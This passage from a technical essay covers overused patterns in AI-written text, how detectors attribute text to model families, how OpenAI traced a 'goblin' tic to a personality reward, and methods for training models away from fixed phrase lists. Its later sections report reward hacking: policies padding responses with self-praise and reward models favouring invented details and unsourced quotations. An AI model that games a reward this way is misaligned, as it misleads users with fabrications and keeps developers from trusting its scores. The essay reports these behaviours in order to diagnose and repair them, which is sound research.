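In fiction, models group by family in a similar way but share more patterns overall. Paech and colleagues compared the fingerprints of many models, which are lists of each model's most overused words and phrases. They measured the average difference between two models' rankings of the same patterns, then grouped the closest models. Models from the same family mostly ended up near one another, which Paech and colleagues take as a reason to profile each model separately.

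Some patterns, however, were overused by most models. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused trigrams for 46 of them.

The method accounts for part of this agreement. "Muttered", "grinned" and "nodded" each appeared on 73% to 82% of the lists, but, as with "stammered", their ratios are high partly because the baseline is general language. "Containment" and "addendum" appeared on about three-quarters of the lists, probably because of what some prompts asked for, since few stories include an addendum.

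The trigrams are better evidence than the words because their baseline consists largely of stories, and they overlap much less between lists. The twentieth most widely shared word was on 63% of the lists, compared with 19% for the twentieth most widely shared trigram. A library for fiction could reasonably have a short general section for phrases like "voice barely above a whisper" and a longer section for each model family.

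Baseline text can also have a distinctive style. For The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026), journalists had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of the magazine's articles, and compared 55,940 sentences by people and models. A model could look odd merely for not sharing the magazine's strong house style, so the journalists also compared the generated articles with reporting from CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. However, they prompted the models with AI-generated summaries of the articles, and a model may have copied some of its stock wording from the summary. They report that the chatbots write in slightly different ways.

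### When the company's name is misleading

Models from the same company write alike enough for other models to recognise the resemblance. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five models to name the writer of each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

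Naming the exact version was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five, identified the version correctly for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The three strongest detectors usually named an older model from the same company instead. Some recognisable traits therefore seem to carry over from one release to the next, but the evidence that successive versions are alike is weak because the detectors had seen little or no writing by the new models.

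According to the detectors' explanations, GPT hedges its claims and relies on aphorisms, Claude treats opposing views charitably and writes understated endings, and Gemini strings adjectives together and invents named sources. A developer could add descriptions of these habits to a library for a judge to use.

A model's style can also come from another company's model. The three strongest detectors attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot as the source of 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3. One possible explanation is distillation, or training a model on another model's output. Anthropic has accused both companies of doing this with Claude.

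A detector may also attribute a text to Claude because it can't identify the model that wrote it, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the other open-weight texts attributed to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are different because the detectors found specific Claude traits, such as dry wit, far more often in their texts than in those of earlier Kimi and GLM models. A developer working with Kimi K3 might therefore do better to start from a Claude library than from one built on Kimi K2.6, though a quick count of each library's patterns in a few hundred Kimi K3 outputs would be a more reliable way to choose.

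### Famous tells go out of date first

The best-known tells are now among the least useful for new models. Graphite found that GPT-6 Astra uses a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often than the human writers did, and em dashes 88% less often. A checker that looked only for these would rate the human articles as worse than Astra's.

Astra's writing has not become more human overall. Graphite also measures divergence, which compares how often two collections of text use each word. A lower value means the collections are more similar. Astra's word use is further from the human articles than that of GPT-4.1, a much older model. Franzen reports divergences of 0.109 for Astra and 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.064 for Opus 5 and 0.052 for Opus 5.5.

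Gregory Druck of Graphite told Franzen that developers probably test for the famous tells and try to remove them. This is a guess, and the word counts can't confirm it, but some evidence supports it for the dash. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of dashes in response to user preferences.

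Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics and counted the dashes. The results can be compared with two later counts for Claude. Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, published one in a post on X on 26 September 2026, according to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report. Franzen reported the other, by Graphite, on 30 September, the day before Graphite published its own update.

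| Writer | Kind of text | Dashes per 1,000 words | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Essays | 10.62 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Essays | 9.09 | Freeburg |
| DeepSeek V3 | Essays | 6.95 | Freeburg |
| Two Llama models | Essays | 0 | Freeburg |
| Human writers | Eight published essays | 3.23 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chat replies | 15.2 | Arena |
| Claude Opus 5 | Articles | 2.92 | Graphite |
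| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chat replies | 0.8 | Arena |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Articles | 0.015 | Graphite |

A pattern library may not carry over even between two uses of the same model. Arena and Graphite both found that dashes almost disappeared between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with drops of 95% and 99%, but they differ on whether Opus 5 overused them. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5 used dashes about as often as people do, while in Arena's chat replies it used them five times as often as in the articles. Slop-guard's limit of one dash per 150 words, or 6.7 per 1,000, would flag the average Opus 5 chat reply but not the average article.

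The human figure is also an unreliable baseline. It comes from only eight essays, which ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 dashes per 1,000 words, and the highest rate exceeded every average in the table.

Freeburg attributes the habit to markdown, the plain-text formatting in which dashes and other symbols mark lists, headings and breaks. Models learn from large amounts of it, and the dash may be the only part of that formatting that still looks normal in a paragraph. When Freeburg told the models to write plain prose without formatting, headings and bullet points almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still produced 9.1 dashes per 1,000 words.

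That result fits the explanation without proving it, since a model could also have learned its dashes from ordinary prose. We have better evidence that later training sets the final rate. Every company presumably trains on a lot of markdown, yet the rates run from zero to more than ten. Freeburg also tested a Llama model before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and the rate fell from 0.49 to zero. The starting rate is only a handful of dashes in ten samples, so this comparison adds little. But if a company can change the rate this much in one round of training, it can do so again at the next release, and a list entry for dashes may then stop working.

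### Training on some models and testing on others

A more direct test than measuring the overlap between lists is to train a classifier on text from some models and check whether it can distinguish human text from text by a model it wasn't trained on. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, ran this test on text in ten genres from 30 models in seven families. Their classifier used 284 interpretable features, such as the share of nouns, the depth of the sentence structure and the number of hedges.

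They scored it with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each score is the average of one score for human text and one for machine text. When the classifier trained and tested on the same family, the mean score was 0.741. When it trained on six families and tested on the seventh, the mean fell to 0.624. The drop was largest for EleutherAI's models, from 0.881 to 0.527. For OpenAI's models the score rose slightly, from 0.555 to 0.610, so training on the other families' text worked at least as well as training on OpenAI's own.

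Most of the loss in performance seems to come from the threshold. The ranking measure fell only from 0.985 to 0.957, so the classifier still gave machine texts higher scores than human ones, but the old threshold was wrong for an unfamiliar model family. The same could happen with a pattern score. If so, a developer who moves to a new model may be able to keep many of the patterns and reset only the threshold, using a sample of the new model's text.

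El Attar and colleagues also compared their classifier with Longformer, a neural network that learns its own criteria from the training texts and doesn't reveal them. They trained both on all 30 models and tested them on four new genres, with machine text from GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | Interpretable features | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, familiar models and genres | 0.832 | 0.907 |
| F1, unseen models and genres | 0.811 | 0.703 |
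| Ranking, familiar models and genres | 0.969 | 0.985 |
| Ranking, unseen models and genres | 0.883 | 0.892 |

The learned detector had a higher F1 on familiar text but a much lower F1 on new text. It still ranked texts slightly better on both, so a better cutoff would probably have recovered much of the lost F1 here too.

Other tests show why detectors should be checked on unseen models. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a classifier with interpretable features scored 0.9996 on the ranking measure and the best neural network scored 0.9998, but these scores are for text similar to the training data, and the machine text came from only two old models. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) found that learned detectors with near-perfect scores on familiar text often performed poorly on new models, prompts or datasets.

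The best current detectors carry over far better. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon, using only a prompt, detected 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. Pangram 4.1, a trained detector, also detected 97% and flagged no human-written texts. On stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the rest of the fiction. Gemini and the other prompted models also quote the passages they base their classifications on. A developer could use those quotations to propose new library entries, then check them by counting.

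### The features that carry over are hard to act on

In El Attar and colleagues' tests, the classifier's performance on unseen models and genres depended mostly on a small group of features that measure vocabulary richness. These include the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number. Removing the group lowered the score from 0.811 to 0.575. Using only this group raised it to 0.894, which means many of the other features were making the classifier worse.

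*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) reached a similar result with 14 features, eight models and five genres. Lexical diversity, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is, was among the five most important features in 13 of 14 comparisons. Entropy, which is higher when a text uses its words more evenly, was in the top five in 12. Other features, such as punctuation, depended much more on the model and the genre.

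Both studies mostly used old or small models. Neither tested a list of phrases, so their results apply more to a library's document statistics than to entries such as "adds another layer".

Shan and colleagues found that the models' vocabulary was more varied than people's, by about two standard deviations. This difference helps identify machine text, but telling an editor to use fewer different words doesn't help much, and a penalty for variety would reward repetition, which readers already dislike. The entries that are useful for revision, such as a particular stock phrase, are the most likely to go out of date.

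A library built on generated text may not suit edited text either. Shan and colleagues found that when models edited human writing, lexical diversity rose only slightly, and entropy fell instead of rising. A developer whose product edits users' drafts should profile the edited drafts, even if a library for the same model's own writing already exists.

### Keeping a library current

Each entry needs a date, the model and version it came from, the kind of text, the human baseline, and the pattern's rate in both the model's text and the baseline. Without these details, nobody can tell whether "delve" is on the list because the current model overuses it or because a model did three years ago. The kind of text matters as much as the version, as the two dash counts for Opus 5 show.

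When a new model comes out, the developer should run the original prompts through it and repeat the full count. Counting only the listed patterns would show which of them had become less common but would miss new ones, which for Astra would have made up more than a third of the list. The patterns a policy produces can also change within a single training run, so a list may need updating before the next release.

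Some entries will seem to come and go by chance. Suppose people use a phrase 10 times per million words, and a model uses it exactly twice as often. In 2,000 stories of 1,000 words each, the model would produce about 40 matches, with a standard error of about 6. The measured ratio could be 1.7 in one sample and 2.3 in the next. If the list required a ratio of at least 2, the phrase would leave and return although the model had not changed. A developer could reduce this problem by adding a pattern when its ratio passes 2 and retiring it only when the ratio falls below 1.5.

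A checker that still deducts points for stale patterns will mostly penalize human writers, who use dashes and the word "landscape" more than Astra does. The developer should stop scoring a retired pattern but keep its record, because older models remain in use and a habit can reverse direction more than once. Claude's score for mannered prose rose by 19% from Opus 4 to Opus 5, then fell by 37% in Opus 5.5.

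## Can pattern counts reveal a fault in the training reward?

When a habit becomes more common from one release to the next, a reward that favours it may be the cause. Counting how often the habit appears can help developers find that reward, as OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin metaphors shows.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked how often it used certain verbal tics. In ChatGPT's responses, "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52%. The company was not alarmed at the time, since a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

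Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked them to Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions were to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

This did not prove that training was at fault, because instructions to be playful could produce mentions of goblins by themselves. But mentions had been rising from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the personality training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it scored the outputs with those words higher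 in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in reward. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. If the datasets were independent, a reward unaffected by the words would favour them in 16 or more of 21 only about 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even if the audit was small, but the extra reward for using the words could have been large or tiny.

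The Nerdy reward applied only to Nerdy responses, but mentions of goblins spread to other responses too. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

Reused training data can strengthen such a habit. When playful responses that mention goblins earn high rewards, the policy writes more of them. Some of those responses then become fine-tuning examples, and the model learns to use the word from them too. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

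OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex not to talk about creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An instruction like this suppresses the habit only in that product, without changing the model.

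### Comparing responses with and without a pattern

Any developer who keeps scored rollouts can run the same comparison for any pattern p. For each prompt, they take the mean reward of the responses that contain p and subtract the mean reward of those that lack it. They then average the differences:

Δ(p) = average over prompts of (mean reward with p − mean reward without p)

A positive Δ(p) means that responses with the pattern tend to score higher. A prompt counts only if some of its responses contain the pattern and others don't.

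The comparison has to stay within each prompt, as this invented example with eight responses per prompt shows:

| Prompt | With "goblin" | Mean reward | Without "goblin" | Mean reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a cave for a fantasy game | 6 | 3.0 | 2 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Explain a tax form | 2 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| All 16 responses together | 8 | 2.5 | 8 | 1.6 | +0.9 |

Within each prompt, the goblin responses score slightly lower, and Δ is −0.15. If the developer pools all the responses, the reward seems to favour goblins strongly, but only because the fantasy prompt has both more goblins and higher rewards.

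When habits vary in degree, a developer can correlate the amount of each with the reward across responses to the same prompt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several of these habits with simple counts, such as the number of characters, exclamation marks or double asterisks (which mark bold text).

Even among responses to the same prompt, the test shows only an association. OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to favour playful writing, and a playful response is more likely to mention a goblin. The reward could have scored those responses highly because of their jokes, regardless of whether they used the word "goblin".

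A developer who wants to repair the reward needs to know what it responds to, which could be the word "goblin" itself or whimsy in general. If it responds to whimsy, penalising "goblin" might just lead the model to use similar words, such as "troll", more often. The distinction may not matter much for predicting what training will do, because the update rewards the whole response, including the word "goblin".

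### Editing the pattern in or out

A stronger test is to add or remove the pattern in one response and score both versions. Suppose a response that includes "think of the cache as a goblin that hoards recent files" gets a reward of 2.1, and the reward drops to 1.6 when the developer changes "a goblin that hoards" to "a shelf that holds". The rest of the response is the same, so the edit caused the drop. But the edit also removed "hoards", which could be the cause, so replacing only "goblin" with "squirrel" would be a narrower test.

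Researchers usually have a language model make the edits, and it may also fix a typo or smooth out a clumsy sentence. *RATE* (2024) corrects for this by rewriting each response twice. In one of its examples, a response with the attribute under test scores −7.6, and a rewrite without the attribute scores −5.6. A second rewrite, which puts the attribute back, also scores −5.6, so the 2-point improvement came from the rewriting and the attribute made no difference. The method is cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Its results suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long responses may be mainly an artefact of cruder comparisons.

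### Do people share the reward model's preferences?

A reward model may favour a pattern because people like it, so a developer also needs to know what people would choose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make 100 pairs of responses for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. In their jargon example, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the other says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

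On average, the four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose jargon over plain language in 47.5% of pairs, which is slightly less than half but more than twice the 20.9% rate for people. They chose list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so that high rate doesn't show that the models favor lists more than people do.

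A model and people may choose a feature equally often but in different pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also measured how often the models disagreed with the human majority, which was in 39.4% of pairs.

The edits sometimes changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer adds useful advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day. Some of the reward models' preference for length may be a preference for such details.

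These preferences may start with small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four reward models, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models by training them on new pairs in which they had added a fault to the rejected response. After training on pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together, the models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time and the version with jargon about 23% of the time, while their score on a general benchmark fell by about 0.9%. It is less clear whether the models agreed with people more often on individual pairs. Training on length alone reduced disagreements by 3.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.

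More recent reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer averaging 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. An older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models picked it less often, so padding could make a correct answer lose to a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

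All five reward models also preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In Liao and colleagues' study, by contrast, models acting as reviewers gave higher scores to papers full of needless qualifications. Developers therefore need to test the particular reward they use, because one judge can reward a habit that another penalizes.

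A reward can also favour the general style of one language model. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten models' writing, relative to the others. The correlations between typicality and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some for individual models reached 0.2 to 0.4. The study did not edit the responses, so this is only an association, but training on such a reward might lead a policy to pick up another model's stylistic habits.

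A bias matters most when it changes which response scores higher. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises formatting, verbosity, tone or template phrases in the preferred response of a pair and checks whether it still outscores the rejected one. If the preferred response scores 0.4 points higher before the edit and 0.1 points lower after it, its lead depended on surface style.

### Padding under two reward designs

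Padding, too, can be a symptom of a faulty reward. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model to write, mostly in Chinese, under two reward designs. One used an ordinary reward model that scores each response by itself. The other used a model that writes a critique of two responses and then scores both. In this pairwise design, a rollout earned +1 if it beat a randomly chosen rollout from its group and −1 otherwise.

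| | Single scores | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of self-explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score on the researchers' own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |

The self-explanation is text added after the story or letter to justify or praise it. It made up about 22% of the average response under single scores and 4.5% under pairwise comparison. It accounted for more than half of the difference in length.

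Jia and colleagues report that the policy trained on single scores began to produce largely unreadable text, yet it got the higher score on WritingBench, a public benchmark. On their own test, which used a separate reward model that agreed well with human ratings, the same policy did far worse than the other. The amount of self-explanation, which is easier to measure than quality, was a better warning sign than the benchmark score.

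These figures don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two runs also used different training algorithms. A developer could isolate it by cutting the self-explanations from a few hundred responses and scoring them again. If the rewards fell, the reward model had been scoring responses higher for the padding. The evidence from human readers is also weak. They compared the two designs only on policies trained from a different starting model. They preferred the pairwise design 28 times and the other 18 times, with 120 ties, so the difference could easily be chance.

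### Finding habits that nobody has listed

OpenAI's first check included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had happened to see a few uses and asked colleagues to add them. A fixed list of known patterns would have missed both words, so nobody would have thought to compare their rewards.

One solution is to have a model propose the patterns. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) gave a language model sampled responses with their rewards and asked it which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. Other models then edited responses to add or remove each proposed feature. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward on average but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually preferred the version without it. The search kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and tested again.

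On a leading open-weight reward model, the search started from spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, and led to triple spaces between words, which raised it and which few people would have thought to list. The search also found unsourced quotations attributed to officials in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details more generally and found they raised the reward by 2.52 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size gives a response a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the responses with invented details only 16% of the time.

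Ten of the 17 features that reached the final test passed it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports a similar search that found six candidate biases in another reward model from just 50 pairs of responses.

Such a search can propose only features that occur in the samples. Wang and colleagues checked this by planting biases, such as extra reward for responses that open with "Sure" or "Certainly". The search was most likely to find a planted bias when many responses had the feature and many didn't, so it might well miss a word as rare as "goblin". It can also find biases that never affect training, such as a reward for triple spaces when the policy never writes them.

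*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and trains policies on the judge's scores. Because the researchers know what the policy may exploit, they can pinpoint the step where reward hacking starts and test whether an automated agent can find it from the training logs.

Another solution is to count every word before and after training, so that nobody has to suspect particular words beforehand. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One was the raw model, and the other had gone through instruction tuning and preference training. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the trained version used significantly more often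 than the raw model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human abstracts.

The method produces false alarms. "Radar" rose from 0.6 to 16.4 uses per million words because several abstracts were about radar and only the trained version discussed the subject. The raw model had used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words, so the large ratio is also an example of the rare-word problem.

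Juzek and Ward also tested whether people favour the words that training had made more common. Raters, mostly from Africa, compared 30 pairs of abstracts in which one version contained many more of these words. They chose that version 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.1. A reward model that learned this preference would accurately reflect its raters' choices but could still train the policy to overuse the words. The developer would then have to decide whether the policy should be trained to suit those raters' taste.

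The same count should work within a single training run, though Juzek and Ward did not test this. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, throughout training. They could have each checkpoint answer the same prompts, count all the words, phrases and openings, and rank the changes by z-score. If "goblin" appeared in 5 of 2,000 responses at one checkpoint and 30 of 2,000 at a later one, the z-score would be about 3.7. Among 20,000 words whose true rates had not changed, only about two would rise that much by chance, so "goblin" would stand out even if nobody had been looking for it. A count of openings would presumably also have caught the counsellor's "Okay".

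Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it could miss a slow rise. If the number of responses containing a word goes from 50 to 60, the z-score is about 1, which nobody would notice, but ten successive increases of 20% would make the word about six times as common. The developer should therefore also compare each checkpoint with the first one.

Many of the words that become more frequent during training will be harmless. A policy that learns to answer in more detail will use more technical terms, and one trained to be playful should use more playful words. The developer can run the with-and-without test on the words that become more frequent, make edits for those the reward seems to favour, and ask readers whether the habit bothers them. Word counts will still miss habits with no fixed wording, such as the counsellor's long restatements of what a client has said, so a judge needs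 to read samples from each checkpoint to catch them.

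## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed list?

A developer who knows which patterns a model overuses can block them as the model writes, or train the model to stop producing them. Most published attempts use a fixed list. The listed patterns usually become much rarer, but other stock phrases may take their place.

### Blocking patterns during generation

The crudest way to block a word is to forbid its first token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. In tests by Paech and colleagues, using this method with a list of 8,000 patterns cut gemma-3-12b's writing score from 67.8 out of 100 to 28.

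Their sampler avoids this by waiting for the whole pattern before it goes back. The first token's new probability is:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The ban strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which divides the probability by ten billion. Before the new draw, a filter called min-p discards every token much less likely than the most likely one.

In the paper's worked example, "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model begins "The art of Tapestry", where "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. With a ban strength of 0.2, the sampler multiplies the probability of "Tapestry" by 10^(−2), reducing it to 0.0099. The filter discards any token less than 10% as likely as the top one. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", so the filter discards it, leaving only "Tapestry". The sampler then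 ignores the match at that position to prevent an endless loop.

A slightly stronger ban (s = 0.3) would spoil this essay. The probability of "Tapestry" would drop to 0.00099, "Mural" would pass the filter, and the model would choose it about one time in three. A safe strength therefore depends on how unlikely the alternatives are. In tests by Paech and colleagues, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories, but still allowed a banned phrase when the prompt asked for a 500-word story that used it exactly three times.

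At full strength, the sampler removed all of the listed patterns, and the writing score rose slightly. But each time the sampler backtracks, it discards text the model has already written, and with a long list this can happen hundreds of times in one response. Generation speed fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000, so generation took about 3 times and 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases because few people need such long lists and the version they timed checks the text only after each chunk.

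### Training on the sampler's corrections

To avoid this overhead, a developer can run the sampler once to collect training examples. Paech and colleagues' training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains only on the next token of an unfinished text. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token that started the banned pattern, and several chosen tokens that would also fit. In one example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

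Training then adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to every token before converting them to probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² or about 7.4 times as likely. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has three terms:

L = L_pref + λ_target × L_target + λ_nontarget × L_nontarget

The first term raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one:

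L_pref = Σ w_c × ln(1 + e^(m − Δ_c)) / Σ w_c

The sums run over the chosen tokens. Δ_c is the logit of chosen token c minus the logit of the rejected token, and m is the target lead, 2 by default. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range 0 to 1. If the logit of "Freya" is 1 below that of "Elara", its weight is 1 and its loss is ln(1 + e³), or about 3.05. If it is 1 above, its weight is 0.5 and its loss is about 1.31. Once it leads by 2, its weight is 0 and this term no longer widens the lead.

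The second term keeps the chosen and rejected tokens from moving further than they need to:

L_target = average over chosen and rejected tokens of max(|y − y_ref| − τ, 0)²

Here y is a token's current logit and y_ref is its logit in the original model. Differences between the two smaller than τ, which is 0.5 in the published settings, incur no penalty.

The third term covers every other token in the vocabulary and has no such allowance:

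L_nontarget = average over all other tokens of (y − y_ref)²

In the published settings, its weight is eight times that of the second term. Training can therefore make "Elara" less likely after "Princess" without changing much else about what the model might write there.

Without these safeguards, training can remove more of the listed patterns while making the model's writing much worse. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the cutoff at m, the share of patterns removed rose from 85% to 98%, but the model repeated single words and its writing score fell from 67.9 to 19.6. Without the second term, training removed 95% of the patterns and the score was 39.7.

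### How FTPO compares with direct preference optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a model on preferences without building a reward model. Each example has a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same prompt, and the loss is:

L_DPO = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

In this formula, π is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. In that case, the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither response. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses' probabilities.

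Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with both methods on the same examples, except that DPO can use only one chosen token at a time.

| Training and list length | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 | 0.888 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 | 0.876 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 0.565 | 0.880 |
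| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 | 0.889 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 | 0.847 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 0.549 | 0.861 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 | 0.864 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and GSM8K a test of school maths. Lexical diversity is relative to the original model.

FTPO did better than DPO in every column, most clearly on long stories, where repetition has more room to build up. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to DPO because the damage it does depends on β, which was 0.1 here. With β at 1.0 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO lost less than 1% of its writing score, but it removed only 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO.

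FTPO also did some damage. With 2,000 patterns, gemma's MMLU accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, and its long stories scored lower. Oddly, neither drop appeared with 8,000 patterns. The table gives one result per setting, so variation between training runs may partly explain this.

The method also worked less well on a larger model. Llama-3.3-70B became repetitive when Paech and colleagues trained several of its layers, so they trained only the output layer. This removed 66% of a 1,000-pattern list, compared with 89% for Mistral-Small.

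Language models judged the writing instead of people. GPT-5 scored the shorter pieces on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. These scores should show whether training has damaged a model, but they don't measure whether readers find the stories less generic. When Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-5, it agreed poorly with professional editors about slop. Paech and colleagues ask for a replication with human raters.

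### Looking for replacements

The removal rates cover only patterns on the list, so they can't show whether gemma started overusing others. Lexical diversity would fall if the model replaced thousands of phrases with a handful, but it would barely change if the model replaced each stock phrase with a different one.

The software that Paech and colleagues released can check whether a model replaces banned patterns with other overused ones. It generates a second set of stories with the bans in force, counts the overused patterns again and can add new ones to the ban list. In the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list, however, the quota for new patterns is zero, so the list never grew.

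One result suggests that training didn't replace the old habits with equally bad ones. The researchers compiled a new fingerprint of the trained gemma's most overused words and phrases, and it was closer to those of human authors than any other model's was. The new count would include any new habits, but the comparison averages over 200 patterns, so a few could go unnoticed.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, looked for replacements directly. They generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models, and in one condition gave each model a list of its own 20 most common character names and told it not to use them. Their measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

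SR = Σ c_i × (c_i − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

N is the number of named characters, and c_i is the number who have name i. If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance is 4 × 3 / (10 × 9), or 13%. The formula needs no list, so a new favourite counts as much as an old one. The researchers then separated the names that had made up at least 2% of a model's original characters from all the others:

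| | Matches on old favourites | Matches on other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
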